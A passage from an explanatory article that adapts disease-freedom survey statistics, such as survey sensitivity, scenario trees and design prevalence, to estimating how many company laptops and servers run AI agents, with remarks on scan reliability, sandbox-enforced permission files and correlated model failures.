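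The next step is to calculate the sensitivity of the whole survey, which is the chance that it finds at least one case if the disease is present at the design prevalence. For a survey of n laptops,

survey sensitivity = 1 − (1 − design prevalence × p)ⁿ

With 300 laptops, a design prevalence of 2% and p = 0.375, this is 90%. A clean survey then gives

chance of freedom = (1 − prior) / (1 − prior × survey sensitivity)

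where the prior is the chance, before the survey, that agents are present at the design prevalence. For simplicity, the formula treats a complete absence of agents as the only alternative. If the prior is 50%, a clean survey raises the chance of freedom to 91%. In a software company where the prior is 90%, the same survey raises it to only 52%.

The p in these formulas often has to come from several kinds of evidence. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007) introduced scenario trees for this purpose in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*. *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* describes such a tree as a chronology of events, which for a sick animal runs from the first visible signs to the report and the laboratory test. Each step has a probability, which can differ between groups of animals.

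The steps from an agent to a file to a hit form the same kind of tree. Here is an example with invented probabilities.

| Kind of agent | Leaves a file | Scan reads that location | Scanner recognises the file | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Home-made script | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

If 70% of the agents are commercial products, p is 0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.54, and 300 clean laptops put an upper limit of 1.8% on prevalence. If only 20% are, p is 0.16 and the limit is 6.1%. The tree shows which probabilities the team needs to measure, but it doesn't supply their values. In this example, getting better at recognizing commercial files would help little if most agents are scripts.

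Martin and colleagues also combine several sources of evidence and allow for dependence between them. Suppose a file scan finds half of all agents and a network scan finds 30%. Together they find 65% if the scans are independent, but only 50% if the file scan also finds every agent that the network scan does.

Two applications of the method are useful for agent surveys. *Combining information from surveys of several species* estimates the chance that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a tapeworm. It assumes that someone follows up every possible positive until it is clear whether it is real, so a scan with unexplained flags is not a clean scan. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a study of polio in Nigeria, accounts for the chance that a monthly sample falls on a day when an infected person is shedding the virus.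 A scan of running processes similarly needs to account for the chance that an agent is idle during the scan, but a scan of files usually doesn't.

Regulators have also changed their wording. For scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, European Union rules once described countries as free of the classical form. As *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains, they now refer to a "negligible risk", partly because the disease is so hard to rule out. A security team could be equally careful:

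> We scanned 300 randomly chosen company laptops between 1 and 12 March 2027 and found no files from the products on our list. In a seeded trial, the scan found 80% of these products. Our result is compatible with up to 1.2% of laptops having one of them. We did not look for home-made scripts or agents that run on a vendor's servers.

### When a clean scan is good evidence

A clean scan is most convincing when the question is narrow. Suppose a company wants to know which laptops have a particular coding agent that always creates a settings folder in the user's profile. The scan runs with administrator rights, so it can read every profile, and in a seeded trial it finds the folder 98% of the time. If 20% of laptops have the agent, a laptop with a clean scan has a 0.5% chance of having it. The same scan is much weaker evidence that the laptop has no agent of any kind.

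Reading an MCP server's code is a better way to identify its privileges than relying on its author's declaration. *AgentBound* (2025) presents software that generates a list of the abilities a server needs. Across 48 servers, 787 of 816 entries (96%) matched lists that people had written. But the generated lists for 20 of the servers had at least one error, and a missing entry could be the one for running commands. The comparison also doesn't show what the servers did when they ran.

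A permissions file is most reliable as evidence when other software enforces it. If a sandbox blocks every action that the file doesn't allow, a file without write access is good evidence that the agent can't write, provided the sandbox works and the agent can't edit the file. A team can test both conditions directly, which is easier than checking whether thousands of authors described their tools accurately.

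The team must also separate clean units from units that it didn't properly scan. Agent Detector reports what it could not read, such as other users' processes when it lacks administrator rights. It also records every completed scan. If a laptop has no record, the detector has failed or been removed, and the team shouldn't count that laptop as clean.

### Few agents can still cause large losses

Even a correct estimate of low prevalence doesn't show that the risk is low. In a company with 10,000 laptops, a prevalence of 1% means 100 laptops with agents.

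The damage also depends on what each agent can reach. Suppose 400 laptops have agents that can spoil a day's work, at a cost of $2,000 each time, and ten database servers have agents that could cause a loss of $1 million. If every agent has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake each year, the expected annual loss is $800 for the laptops and $10,000 for the servers. A survey that missed all ten servers would still count 400 of the 410 machines, but a forecast based on it would leave out 93% of the expected loss.

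Meletis and colleagues describe a way to account for this when designing a survey. They multiply the chance of missing an infection by the cost of its consequences, add the cost of the survey, and choose the design with the lowest total. By this measure, it can be worth inspecting every database server by hand while scanning only a sample of laptops.

Many losses can also happen at once. Stein notes that many agents run on the same few language models, so a fault in one model affects every agent built on it. If 100 agents fail independently, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year, there is about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a year, usually affecting a single laptop. If there is instead a one in 1,000 chance per year that a faulty model update makes all 100 fail at once, the average number of failures is the same, but the company would have to restore 100 laptops on the same day.
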